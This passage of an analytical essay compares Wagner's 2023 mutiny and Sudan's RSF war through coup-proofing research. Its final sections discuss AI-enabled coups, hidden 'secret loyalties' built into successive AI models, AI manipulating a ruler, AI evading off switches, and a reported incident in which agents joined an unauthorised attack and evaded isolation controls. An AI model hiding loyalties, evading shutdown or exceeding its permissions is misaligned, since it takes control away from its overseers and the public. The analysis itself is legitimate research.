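Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, published the estimate of 100,000 RSF fighters shortly before the war. De Waal thought the RSF had become as powerful as the army by 2019, because its skill and experience made up for its lack of tanks and aircraft. Wagner, by contrast, never came close to matching the Russian army in power.

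Putin's position made a quick settlement possible. The march lost most of its purpose once he publicly sided with Shoigu, and he could offer Prigozhin terms on behalf of the whole state. In Sudan, Burhan was both the head of state and the commander of one of the rival forces, so Hemedti had no higher authority to appeal to. Hemedti asked to report to a civilian president, who would have been above both generals, but Sudan had not yet appointed one. Foreign mediators could not take on that role. The United States and Saudi Arabia got both sides to sign a declaration on protecting civilians and then a short ceasefire in May 2023, but the fighting continued.

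Bashir's fall is a reason not to make too much of this. He had authority over both the army and the RSF, and they removed him together. A ruler can settle a dispute between rival armed forces only as long as their officers expect one another to obey him.

The RSF's presence in Khartoum helps explain why the crisis escalated so fast. Prigozhin was on the road for most of a day, so he could see that the army was not joining him while he still had time to turn back. In Khartoum the two forces were close enough to fight from the first hour, and neither commander had that chance to reconsider. But the war continued after the army retook the city, so the RSF's presence there does not explain why it lasted.

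That was most likely the RSF's base outside the capital. Hage Ali and Ali pointed out in the first two weeks of the war that if the army drove Hemedti out of Khartoum, he could still mobilise Arab tribes in Darfur and beyond. The RSF lost Khartoum but took El Fasher five months later. It also had supply routes that the army did not control. Lechner reports that fuel and ammunition came through Libya and the UAE used a field hospital in Chad as cover for sending weapons. Prigozhin had no region to retreat to and no comparable supply routes inside Russia.

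The lack of a ruler above both generals therefore best explains why nobody stopped the fighting in its first days, while its length is best explained by the RSF's size and independent base. If Sudan had differed from Russia in only one of these ways, the base would probably have mattered more, because a Wagner that held a Russian border region with its own gold mines could have kept fighting after Putin denounced it.

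Two cases cannot prove this, because every difference in the table would make a longer war more likely in Sudan than in Russia. Separating the effects of these differences would require other cases, such as an auxiliary as strong as the RSF under a ruler as secure as Putin, or a force as dependent as Wagner in a country with nobody in charge. Chance also played a part, since a few defections might have turned Prigozhin's mutiny into a longer war. Both cases ended in violence, so they cannot show how often a demand for integration leads to a revolt. Kadyrov's men received the same order as Wagner in June 2023 and signed within days.

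## What the cases have in common and what other governments did

Demands for integration led to a war in Sudan and a mutiny in Russia, but most forces that faced such a demand complied without fighting. The table compares Wagner and the RSF with Russian forces that complied or that the Defence Ministry created itself.

| Force | Independent income | Personal loyalty | Heavy weapons | Rivals | Demand | Outcome |
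|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | some, from foreign business | strong, to Prigozhin | tanks, air defence | army, Rosgvardia | ministry contracts within three weeks | mutiny, then break-up |
| Akhmat | little | strong, to Kadyrov | some | army, Wagner | the same contracts | signed |
| Africa Corps | little | no personal leader | tanks, artillery | Wagner | ministry command from the start | no revolt |
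| Volunteer drone units | donations | local | none | regular units, Rubikon | disband or join official units | protests, no revolt |
| RSF | large, from gold | strong, to Hemedti | few | army | merger within two years | war |

Heavy weapons do not explain why some forces fought and others did not. The Africa Corps has tanks in Mali and has never rebelled, while the RSF had few tanks or aircraft when it began fighting the Sudanese army. The presence of rival forces does not explain it either, since every force in the table had rivals. Modern Diplomacy puts Rosgvardia at 300,000 to 400,000 people, at least twelve times as many as Prigozhin claimed for his mutiny, yet it did not stop him.

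Independent income fits the outcomes better, though Wagner fits less neatly because it rebelled while the state was paying most of its costs. Private money, such as the RSF's gold, probably has more effect on how long a force can fight than on whether it starts.

Wagner, the RSF and Akhmat all had fighters loyal to one man. Akhmat probably differed from the other two in how much its commander would have lost by meeting the demand.

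### When a ruler takes autonomy back

Wagner and the RSF had each spent about a decade outside the regular army, and each fought when someone tried to end that arrangement. This suggests that an auxiliary is most dangerous when the ruler tries to end its autonomy, as one would expect from the commitment problem.

But most commanders who face such a demand do not revolt. More than 20 volunteer detachments had signed the ministry's contracts by 22 June 2023, and only Wagner marched. Most of the others were too small to try. The volunteer drone units later lost everything at once, and some of their members died, but a few dozen pilots could not resist a regiment.

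Akhmat is the more useful comparison because it was strong enough that a refusal would have mattered. Kadyrov signed, but he lost far less by the order than Prigozhin would have. His case therefore fits the pattern only if the danger depends on how much power a demand would take from the commander, and how soon. It also means a ruler can integrate a force peacefully by leaving its commander most of his power.

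Growing hostility may cause both the demand for integration and the revolt, because rulers tend to demand integration when they already fear a force. Shoigu issued his order after months of public abuse from Prigozhin, and Burhan and Hemedti had been preparing for a confrontation while they negotiated. Some fighting might have broken out in either country even without a deadline.

A ruler who never tries to integrate his auxiliaries into the regular army avoids provoking a mutiny that way, but they can still turn on him. Hemedti helped remove Omar al-Bashir while Bashir was relying on Hemedti's RSF for protection.

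### De Bruin's evidence on counterbalancing

Five forces from two countries are too few to show how such arrangements usually turn out. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, tested counterbalancing across many more in her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, and records how each state commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed them. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*, 2021). De Bruin included cases where counterbalancing failed, whereas many earlier studies looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, and so could not show whether counterbalancing had kept them there.

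In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that an armed group outside the army is a counterweight only if it reports to the regime independently of the military and has access to the centres of power that plotters need to seize. The RSF met both conditions once Bashir brought it to Khartoum, and Rosgvardia meets them in Moscow. It is doubtful that Wagner did, because its men were mostly at the front or abroad. It could compete with the generals for money and praise, but it was badly placed to defend the Kremlin against them.

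Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, but De Bruin's first finding is that attempts against rulers who counterbalance succeed less often. The size of the army does not seem to explain the difference, since military strength is only weakly correlated with either coup success or counterbalancing.

De Bruin examined 16 of the attempts closely, 12 unsuccessful and four successful, to see why attempts failed. Plotters in a divided security sector have trouble coordinating because the heads of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. She found that a commitment problem mattered more than coordination. After a coup, the new rulers have reason to disband the old ruler's guard, since he might use it to return to power. They cannot credibly promise to keep it, so the guard does better to resist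 the coup.

That reasoning also helps explain Wagner's mutiny, although De Bruin did not write about it. An auxiliary force that fears being disbanded will defend its ruler against a coup, but if the ruler himself proposes to disband it, the same fear gives it a reason to fight him. Counterbalancing therefore works best while the force believes the ruler's promise to keep it.

Her second finding is that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts, and that creating a new counterweight raises the risk of one in the following year, apparently because regular soldiers resent the new force. Whether a counterweight makes the ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the chance of an attempt. In an invented example, a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts would succeed, so his yearly risk of falling is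 2 per cent. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but raises the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent, his risk falls to 1.8 per cent. If the chance of an attempt rises to 7 per cent instead, his risk rises to 2.1 per cent.

The two effects may also come at different times. De Bruin found that coup attempts rise in the year after a force is created, while the lower success rate should last as long as the force can resist a coup. A ruler may therefore have to survive a dangerous first year before he benefits. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* also treats timing as essential to successful coup-proofing.

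The type of force also seems to matter. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. De Bruin found no statistically significant change for presidential guards and militarised police, though this doesn't show that they are safe. Her case studies only partly match these results. As the statistics would suggest, Sierra Leone and Cuba succeeded in building counterweights with paramilitary police, and Mali failed with a popular militia. But Kwame Nkrumah also failed in Ghana, where he used a presidential guard.

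De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes escalation more likely. She compares two attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless coup in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Of her findings, this one most closely matches Sudan, where two forces able to fight each other shared a capital.

Her dataset ends before Sudan created the RSF and before Russia created Wagner and Rosgvardia. It also concerns traditional military coups, so its main results show whether an auxiliary protects the ruler from his army. They support Putin's reasons for wanting a counterweight to his generals, but they provide much less evidence about the chance that the counterweight will turn on him.

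Other researchers disagree about how much protection rulers get. Powell's dissertation found coup-proofing effective at preventing coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became rarer but that an incumbent's risk of being overthrown in one during his longer time in office stayed constant. The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to know how much her results on coup success would change with different measures of counterbalancing. Some of the disagreement may arise because "coup-proofing" can also include promoting loyalists and paying soldiers well, whereas De Bruin studied only rival forces.

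### What the data cannot show about cause

A ruler who expects a coup has good reason to create a new guard. If a coup attempt follows a year later, the guard may have provoked it, or the ruler may have been right to worry. Both cases look the same in a dataset. De Bruin argues that counterbalancing provokes coup attempts, but as The Strategy Bridge notes, she acknowledges that her statistics cannot rule out that rulers were responding to an existing threat.

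Her comparison between types of force has a similar weakness, because rulers choose the type. Böhmelt and Clayton, in *Auxiliary Force Structure*, examine why states employ the security forces they do. A government may raise a popular militia because it cannot afford trained police, and a government that poor may face more coups anyway. History also limits the choice. France created paramilitary units throughout its colonies, and many states that inherited these units used them to counterbalance their armies. Where no such units existed, the regular army was often strong enough to stop the government from creating any.

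How researchers define a coup attempt can also affect their findings. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* calls the Wagner mutiny a hybrid event. Wagner defied the chain of command, which was mutiny, but it also promised that Russia would soon have a new president, which sounds like a coup. Putin warned of civil war. Coding the event as a coup adds a failed attempt against a ruler who counterbalanced, which makes counterbalancing look more effective, while coding it as a mutiny excludes the most serious armed challenge of Putin's rule.

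Research on militias comes closer to the question of when an auxiliary turns. Sabine Carey, Neil Mitchell and colleagues have built a database of pro-government militias around the world. Carey and Mitchell (2022), in *Pro-Government Militias Database Version 2.1 Codebook*, list the information they record about each group, including whether it was a private military company, who created it, how it paid for itself, and whether deniability or coup-proofing was among the benefits it offered the government. They also distinguish several ways in which a militia's service can end:

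- the militia disarms
- the government or the borders change
- the militia defects
- the government defects
- the regular forces absorb it

Separate entries record whether the group later became a rebel force. Allowing for defection by either side is useful because in a commitment problem each has reason to fear that the other will defect. For instance, Bashir's first break with the Janjaweed came after he disowned them, while Prigozhin broke with a state that still wanted his men.

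A researcher could use these records to compare militias that regular forces absorbed with militias that defected, and check whether those with their own income defected more often. That would be a better test than the table of five forces above. But the categories describe how a militia's service ended, not whether the government had first demanded integration. A militia that rebels against such a demand is recorded as a defection, so counting only the absorbed militias would make integration look far safer than it is.

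The sources may bias the database in the opposite direction. It relies on news reports, academic work, Wikipedia, and reports by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. It probably undercounts peaceful integrations, because journalists cover revolts but may never report that a few hundred village guards signed army contracts.

Even when a ruler successfully integrates a militia into the army, any generous terms he offered its leader to prevent a revolt may give his regular officers a reason to plot against him. De Bruin's later research on Burundi and Guinea-Bissau, which Hamilton College summarises, examined peace agreements that brought former enemies into the state. She argues that such agreements can raise the risk of a coup because established elites fear losing status. Sudan's generals had similar worries about Hemedti.

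### Did other governments become warier?

A ruler may distrust auxiliaries more after June 2023 and still employ them because he needs their services. Lassila and Zavadskaya make this point about Putin, whose system depends on informal actors to make up for inefficient official ones. Governments' later actions are therefore an imperfect guide to what they thought, and their public statements are even less reliable.

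Belarus took in the mutineers within weeks. In July 2023 the Belarusian Defence Ministry announced that Wagner fighters were training its territorial defence troops near Osipovichi. It then announced that they were exercising with its special forces near Brest, close to the Polish border. Lukashenko presented the men as a source of combat experience, which his own army lacked.

Most of the Wagner fighters had left Belarus by early 2024. Lukashenko may have been wary of them, but he was also unwilling to pay them. He seems to have wanted instructors without the cost of a private army, which made sense whether or not the mutiny had frightened him.

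Military governments in the Sahel continued to hire Russians after the mutiny. Mali kept Wagner and later accepted the Africa Corps, while Burkina Faso and Niger received their first Russian instructors within ten months of the mutiny. Plichta and Faulkner (2024), in *Russia's mercenaries are bolstering autocratic regimes in the Sahel*, argue that Moscow's mercenaries did not cause the region's retreat from democracy but protect and embolden its military rulers. The order of events supports the first part, since officers had already seized power in Burkina Faso and Niger when the instructors arrived. The second part is harder to verify, because nobody knows how secure these juntas would have been without the Russians.

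The juntas may have hired mercenaries without thinking them safe. But a foreign contingent of a few hundred or a few thousand men is more likely to abandon a ruler than to replace him, because it has no local following and depends on Moscow for aircraft and heavy weapons. For officers who took power by force and fear that their colleagues will do the same, foreigners may even be the safer guards, since a new junta could send them home and they therefore have a reason to protect the current one.

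Russia's clients also disagreed about which Russians to trust. Burkina Faso chose men from Russia's defense ministry over Wagner, but this may not have been a response to the mutiny, because its leader had other reasons to be wary of Wagner. Officials in the Central African Republic knew about the mutiny and still preferred Wagner.

China's Foreign Ministry called the mutiny Russia's internal affair and supported Moscow's efforts to maintain stability. The historian Rana Mitter argued in a Project Syndicate commentary that the march would have reminded China's leaders of the warlord era a century earlier.

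In his account, the trouble began with the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, a civil war that the Qing dynasty's own armies could not win. The emperor let provincial leaders raise forces, which defeated the rebels, but military power moved from the centre to the provinces. After the last emperor fell, the general Yuan Shikai used an army personally loyal to him to push aside the republic's first president. When Yuan died in 1916, regional commanders divided up the country and fought over its few dependable revenues, especially the customs service.

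Those years led the Communists to insist, in Mao Zedong's words, that "the Party commands the gun", and the People's Liberation Army still belongs to the Party, not the state. Mitter adds that Xi Jinping purged many generals soon after taking power, and that Bo Xilai, a senior figure whom the Party purged in 2012, was widely rumoured to have been in contact with rogue army leaders. Mitter expected the Politburo to conclude from events in Russia that its own ruthlessness had paid off.

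That is a reasonable guess about what Chinese leaders thought, but Mitter cites no official who said so. The policies began decades before the mutiny, or about ten years before it in Xi's case, so the mutiny cannot have caused them and at most confirmed a view that Beijing already held.

Writing during the crisis, Mitter saw a risk that Russia would split between four or five factions with their own armies. That did not happen. His comparison with Chinese warlords fits Sudan better than Russia in one respect. The warlords held provinces and could fight over tax revenue, much as the RSF holds Darfur and sells gold, whereas Wagner held no territory in Russia.

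The long-term changes in Mitter's history are more relevant to Russia. The provincial armies helped save the Qing dynasty in the 1860s, and nearly half a century passed before its fall left China to the warlords. Kimberly Marten has a similar worry about what Rosgvardia and the Chechen forces will do after Putin.

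## What analysts infer for autonomous weapons and AI agents

The forces discussed so far were made up of people, who wanted pay and feared punishment. A ruler may one day be able to replace many of them with weapons or AI agents that select and carry out actions without a human deciding each one. Analysts disagree about whether that would make the ruler safer.

Analysts of autonomous weapons and AI agents have paid little attention to Wagner. The main text of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, never mentions the mutiny. Veitch, who doubts that any state can control autonomous AI, doesn't mention it in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) either. Nor does *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a newsletter essay by anchovyhouse that compares AI with medieval slave soldiers. The two subjects are linked by research on coups in general. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites De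 Bruin's book on counterbalancing and Naunihal Singh's on coups, and thanks De Bruin for her comments. But these writers did not themselves draw lessons from Prigozhin's mutiny for autonomous weapons such as drone fleets.

### Machines in place of disloyal men

Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their decisions, and either group can refuse. An AI workforce would need no persuading if its developers trained it to put one person's orders above everything else. Forethought's study calls such a system "singularly loyal", meaning only that it reliably follows that person's orders, whether or not it has feelings about him.

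Singular loyalty would clearly appeal to a ruler who remembers June 2023. In Feaver's model an agent obeys when p × q × L, the expected punishment, is greater than G, the gain from disobeying. Rulers have usually tried to raise the expected punishment through inspection and punishment, whereas singular loyalty lowers G. If training makes disobedience count as a loss in itself, G is below zero and the system obeys even when nobody is watching. Such a system would not stay in barracks to see which side was winning. It would also have no reason to resist integration, since a drone, unlike Prigozhin, has no business empire or immunity from prosecution to lose.

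A ruler might need only a modest number of such reliable machines to decide a crisis, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought warns that a president could use the same machines to overthrow a constitution. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power grows. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

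*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that states and economies serve people's interests tolerably well partly because they cannot function without people's work. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Even cruel regimes of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but a regime run by machines might survive that failure. The argument explains why a ruler might want to automate, but it does not show that he would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also consider it possible that much of the power would pass to the AI systems themselves.

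The argument for singular loyalty depends on AI far beyond what existed when the study appeared in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Cost is another obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate of $18 an hour to run a humanoid robot, which mass production might bring below $1. A month of continuous use would therefore cost about $13,000 now and might later cost under $720, compared with the roughly $1,650 a month that Putin's figures imply for a Wagner fighter. These figures understate the cost of a combat robot, because the estimate spreads its price over a working life that combat would shorten. However, the state would not have to compensate a family when a robot was destroyed.

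The study also suggests that AI systems probably would not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It predicts that developers would face pressure to make military systems follow the law, though that pressure would presumably be much weaker in a country where the ruler controls the courts and the press.

### A subordinate the ruler cannot do without

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that autocrats should be terrified of AI. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he notes that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. A dictator who comes to depend on an AI system more capable than himself faces the same risk from that system.

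Harari thinks democracies are harder for an AI system to capture than dictatorships. In a second interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says a system that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". It would not need armed force, because a ruler who gets all his information from the system will give the orders its reports lead him to give.

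The Roman examples show what ambitious people do with access to a ruler, but they cannot show that an AI system would do the same. Harari himself calls it extremely unlikely that a single computer would decide to take over the world. His stronger argument, which does not require AI to be ambitious, is that AI makes mistakes and a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them. In June 2023 Kremlin officials thought Prigozhin's march was a bluff until Rostov fell. If everyone in the Kremlin had consulted the same AI system and it had made the same misjudgement, nobody would have had an independent source to check it against.

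Harari also argues that AI might make centralised states more efficient, even as it makes their rulers easier to capture. The Soviet Union concentrated information in one place, and the officials there could not process it fast enough to make good decisions. AI might remove that weakness.

Veitch, a law professor in Hong Kong, focuses on punishment. Authoritarian states are practised at tracking and imprisoning suspects, but an AI agent has no body to lock up, and it can move, change or multiply very quickly. In Feaver's terms, L is zero, so better surveillance alone achieves nothing. The state also cannot appeal to honour or sacrifice, because an agent can only imitate them, and Veitch writes that "machine loyalty" is in human terms "no loyalty at all".

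This may matter less to a ruler than it seems. Veitch compares applying the law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but armies relied on horses for centuries and controlled them with training and reins. A ruler needs machines to behave reliably, whatever their motives, and the convicts who joined Wagner for a pardon were not driven by honour either. Veitch's stronger point is that autonomous systems may develop unpredictably. If he is right, developers cannot guarantee the singular loyalty that Forethought describes. Whether he is right is a technical question that cannot be settled from the history of human subordinates.

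Medieval Muslim rulers tried to create loyal soldiers. From the ninth century, the Abbasid caliphs bought foreign boys and trained them as soldiers for 10 to 15 years. These were the Mamluks, whose name means "those who are owned". They converted to Islam and received their freedom and grants of land. They could not found powerful families because their sons could not become Mamluks and their land went back to the state when they died.

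In the 13th century al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought a thousand enslaved boys to serve as soldiers, known as Mamluks, because he was afraid of his own relatives. They later defeated a French crusade and captured King Louis IX. When al-Salih died, his son Turanshah tried to reassert control by threatening to purge the senior Mamluks. They killed him on 2 May 1250, and Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria for the next 267 years.

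The essay by anchovyhouse is half satire, and anchovyhouse warns in a footnote against concluding that deploying AI agents is like owning slave soldiers. Still, the Mamluk coup resembles events in Russia and Sudan, because the force struck when a ruler moved to take back power from it. The coup also shows a weakness of loyalty to one person. The Mamluks had served al-Salih well, but their loyalty did not pass to his heir. A ruler who has machines obey him alone would have to decide who inherits their obedience, and that person would have a reason to hasten the succession.

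The Mamluks gained full control over recruiting and training new Mamluks only in the late 13th century, so this control helps explain how they kept power but not how they took it. An AI system that trained its own successors would be in a similar position. But the Mamluks were people who stood to lose their rank and perhaps their lives, so their history is not evidence that an AI system would resist a purge.

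### Control by whoever builds, updates or commands the machines

The ruler may not be the one who decides whose orders the machines follow. Forethought calls a system secretly loyal if it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Suppose the head of a leading AI company replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He has them build the same hidden obedience into the next generation, which does the same to its successors. If the army tests the finished product, finds nothing wrong and deploys it, the executive can order a coup at any time.

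Each step could fail. When the study appeared, developers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would very probably have noticed. Davidson and his co-authors expect this protection to weaken once AI does most of the development work. They accept that detection methods will improve too, but an outside auditor might have weaker AI than the company it was inspecting.

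*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally, suggests that a coup could come from the AI system itself, from people with privileged access to it, or from people who gained access illegitimately. Traditional coups require many conspirators, any of whom may talk. Prigozhin needed thousands of men, and the FSB reportedly discovered his plan two days in advance. A plot by three executives and their software, by contrast, would give Feaver's "fire alarms" much less to detect.

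In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology, doubts that machines will simply replace soldiers. New technology often makes other work more valuable. The car replaced the horse but needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Military AI likewise depends on people who supply data, write and repair software, and run the organisations around it. Lindsay thinks these conditions exist in commerce but are hard to reproduce in war, which is rare, confusing and full of deception.

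His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The designers would have to guess what enemy weapons and decoys looked like, and could never test the system under realistic conditions. Other military software had become reliable only because people kept repairing it in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and crews in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

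AI has advanced much since Lindsay wrote, and the war in Ukraine supplies the sort of combat data he thought scarce. But equipment and jamming there change quickly, so data and software lose their value unless technicians and suppliers keep updating them. Lindsay does not claim that these people could seize power, but his account of how much automation depends on them makes that inference more plausible. Elon Musk, a foreign businessman, disrupted the Russian army's communications by disabling its forces' Starlink terminals.

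One remedy is to buy from several suppliers, which is counterbalancing applied to machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its weapons. A ruler with one supplier faces a 10 per cent risk of losing control of everything. If he divides his force between three suppliers and a takeover requires two of them to be disloyal to the same outsider, the risk is at most

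(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. But the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The ruler becomes less likely to fall at once and more likely to find his machines fighting one another, much as De Bruin found that armed counterweights make a failed coup more likely to escalate. And if all three suppliers build their weapons with AI from the same company, as Forethought warns they might, a single hidden loyalty could run through all of them and the risk goes back to 10 per cent.

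An autocrat has ways to control suppliers inside his own country. According to PONARS Eurasia, Russian businessmen who had become rich and independent before Putin took power had to submit to him, go into exile or face prison in the early 2000s. The head of an AI company could face the same choice. Such threats work less well on a foreign supplier, and they don't work on someone whose secret the state hasn't discovered.

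Of the three dangers, a supplier or commander who controls the machines seems the most likely in the near future. It requires only someone with access and a motive, not machines that are perfectly obedient or have ambitions of their own. It is also the closest to the Wagner case, because Prigozhin was a contractor who stood between the ruler and the fighters.

### How far the comparison with Wagner holds

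Wagner's fighters and their commander posed different problems for Putin. The table therefore separates autonomous machines from the people who build or command them.

| Feature | Wagner in 2023 | The machines | Their builders and commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | state budget and foreign business | none, unless agents control money | sales or a military budget |
| Recruits | volunteers and convicts | manufactured or copied | a small skilled staff |
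| Grievance | shells, contracts, treatment by the army | no known equivalent | loss of contracts or control |
| Public following | large but shallow | not needed | possible |
| Coordination | failed to win defections | potentially fast | few conspirators needed |
| Supply | ammunition and aircraft from the army | power, parts, communications, updates | chips, factories, state orders |
| Punishment | difficult during a battle | useless, but shutdown may work | possible if the state finds them |

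The comparison between Wagner and autonomous weapons is weakest on money. Drones have no income of their own, as Wagner had from its gold mines, and a state can ground them by no longer paying for their batteries. Software agents might be different. Veitch describes AI agents that manage their own financial and computing resources on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. An agent that could buy its own computing power would have something like Prigozhin's reserve, though not his weapons.

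Barany observed that the quality of Wagner's men fell as the group filled up with convicts. Copies of a program do not get worse as their number grows, but they all share the same faults, whereas Wagner's men had to make up their minds separately. Forethought fears that a few shared weaknesses might let an attacker disable or seize most of an army's autonomous weapons at once.

A commentary in UnHerd argues that Prigozhin channelled the resentment of neglected soldiers and that Putin neutralised him by appeasing it. Machines have no resentment for a rebel to exploit or a ruler to appease. Popularity like Prigozhin's also matters less in an automated army, because a commander whose weapons obey his codes does not have to be liked, though a following might still make the government slower to arrest him.

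Prigozhin failed partly because he could not coordinate with people outside his own force. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, thought a politicised and corrupt chain of command had probably paralysed most Russian units. According to CEPA, the army and security services learned from the mutiny to stay out of any crisis involving the ruler's inner circle. Autonomous weapons would not hesitate for such reasons, which would help whoever commands them, whether ruler or rebel.

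AI could also influence the officers who remain. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack a system that most of an army uses for advice and use it to spread the claim that the coup already has broad support. In the earlier invented example, an officer resists only if he thinks the chance that others will resist is above two-thirds. A false message from a system they trust could lower every officer's estimate below that level at the same time. Plotters can seize a broadcasting station for the same purpose, but officers know that the announcer may be speaking under threat.

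There is now some evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents under test had joined an unauthorised attack on an outside company.

The incident shows that a large group of agents can act together against its operator's rules without wages, a grievance or a leader like Prigozhin. That weakens any assumption that machines are safe because they lack human reasons to rebel. It does not show that armed machines would mutiny. The agents had no weapons, and they were operating under reduced safeguards in an internal evaluation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging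 Face incident*, the investigators traced the agents' motive to the test itself, so the agents were not seeking political power. One incident also cannot show how often agents would behave like this under normal safeguards, or whether a weapon with narrower software could do anything similar.

The comparison holds best for supply. Wagner needed the army's shells to fight a long battle, just as a drone fleet would need electricity, spare parts and new software. In both cases the supplier has power over the force, but Putin's own defense ministry supplied the shells, whereas a private or foreign company may supply the software.

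A ruler cannot punish a machine but may be able to switch it off. Forethought recommends a remote switch under human control, hard-coded so that it works whatever the AI has learned. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that conventional weapons can have such switches, but that a sufficiently advanced AI might treat any control as an obstacle and get around it. The 2026 incident gives this worry some support because the agents evaded controls meant to isolate them from the internet. However, evading isolation is different from resisting shutdown, and a simple circuit in a drone may be much harder to defeat than a software barrier.

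A remote off switch can also fail when the AI is not clever. One reason to give a drone autonomy is to let it keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, but jamming may also block the order to shut down. Designers could make the drone stop whenever it lost contact, but then the enemy could stop it by jamming. The ruler would also have to guard the switch closely, because a plotter who captured it could disarm him.

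Putin's closest equivalent to an off switch was Wagner's pay. According to Jason Pack's article for NATO and Global Enduring Disorder, the Kremlin threatened to stop paying salaries after 1 July to fighters who had not signed with the Defence Ministry. That gave Prigozhin three weeks to revolt. A ruler could shut down machines without notice, which would remove much of the danger. But if the machines were holding the front, he would hesitate because switching them off might lose the war. Putin did not cut off Wagner's shells during the battle for Bakhmut for the same reason.

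### Does fear of losing control slow adoption?

Harari advises autocrats like Putin not to rush to embrace AI. If they already share his view, autocracies can be expected to adopt autonomous weapons more slowly than other states. But his advice is not evidence that any ruler has followed it.

Fear could also have the opposite effect, because a ruler who distrusts his generals has a reason to replace them with machines. In the earlier invented example, the ruler's yearly risk of losing office to a coup is 2 per cent. Suppose that machines would cut the risk from his own officers to 0.5 per cent but add a yearly risk c that a supplier or the system itself takes control. He is safer with the machines if c is below 1.5 per cent, but c is very hard to estimate because a hidden loyalty is designed to escape his tests. Two equally frightened rulers could therefore choose differently, depending on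 whether they feared their officers or their engineers more.

Competition with foreign rivals gives rulers a reason to adopt autonomous weapons and AI despite the risks. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about full autonomy but thinks competition will probably drive them to deploy it. Veitch thinks economic competition will draw authoritarian states into the AI race despite the dangers to them. Both are forecasts, and a ruler might still consider a coup more dangerous than a lost battle.

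China's leaders worry a great deal about the army's loyalty. Lee, also writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Xi Jinping has replaced hundreds of generals and other senior officers with men who offered him their allegiance. Yet China, like the United States, has commissioned studies of military AI and built working prototypes, according to Lindsay. So fear of disloyal officers has not led Beijing to reject the technology. That fear may have slowed the move from prototypes to weapons in service, or it may be one reason the technology appeals to Beijing.

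Russia's official statements on human control are too ambiguous to show whether the Kremlin fears autonomous weapons. Its reform of volunteer drone units doesn't show this either, because human pilots steered those drones.

A ruler who refuses autonomy keeps a person in charge of each strike and accepts slower or less effective weapons, another case of the loyalty-effectiveness trade-off. A ruler who centralises command may let the weapons choose their own targets, provided that his own people decide who can launch, update or disable them. Observers could easily mistake the second policy for the first, because both involve new restrictions on commanders in the field. Different evidence would point to each:

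| Where to look | Signs of refusing autonomy | Signs of centralising command |
|---|---|---|
| Front line | people choose every target even where autonomous weapons work | weapons choose targets under rules from the capital |
| Spending | money goes to crewed and remote-controlled weapons | money goes to autonomous weapons from trusted suppliers |
| Software | designers remove or disable autonomous functions | a few officials control updates and shutdown codes |
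| Ruler's guard | autonomous weapons arrive last or never | autonomous weapons arrive early, under his personal command |

Even clear evidence that a ruler had refused autonomous weapons would not prove that the ruler feared a revolt. The weapons may be unreliable, the army may lack chips, or lawyers may object. Comparing Russia with Ukraine would help, since both armies face similar jamming and similar pressure to automate, but only Russia has had a mutiny. If Ukraine used autonomous weapons and Russia did not, despite being able to build them, fear of losing control would become a more plausible explanation. Records of leaders' deliberations would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish them.

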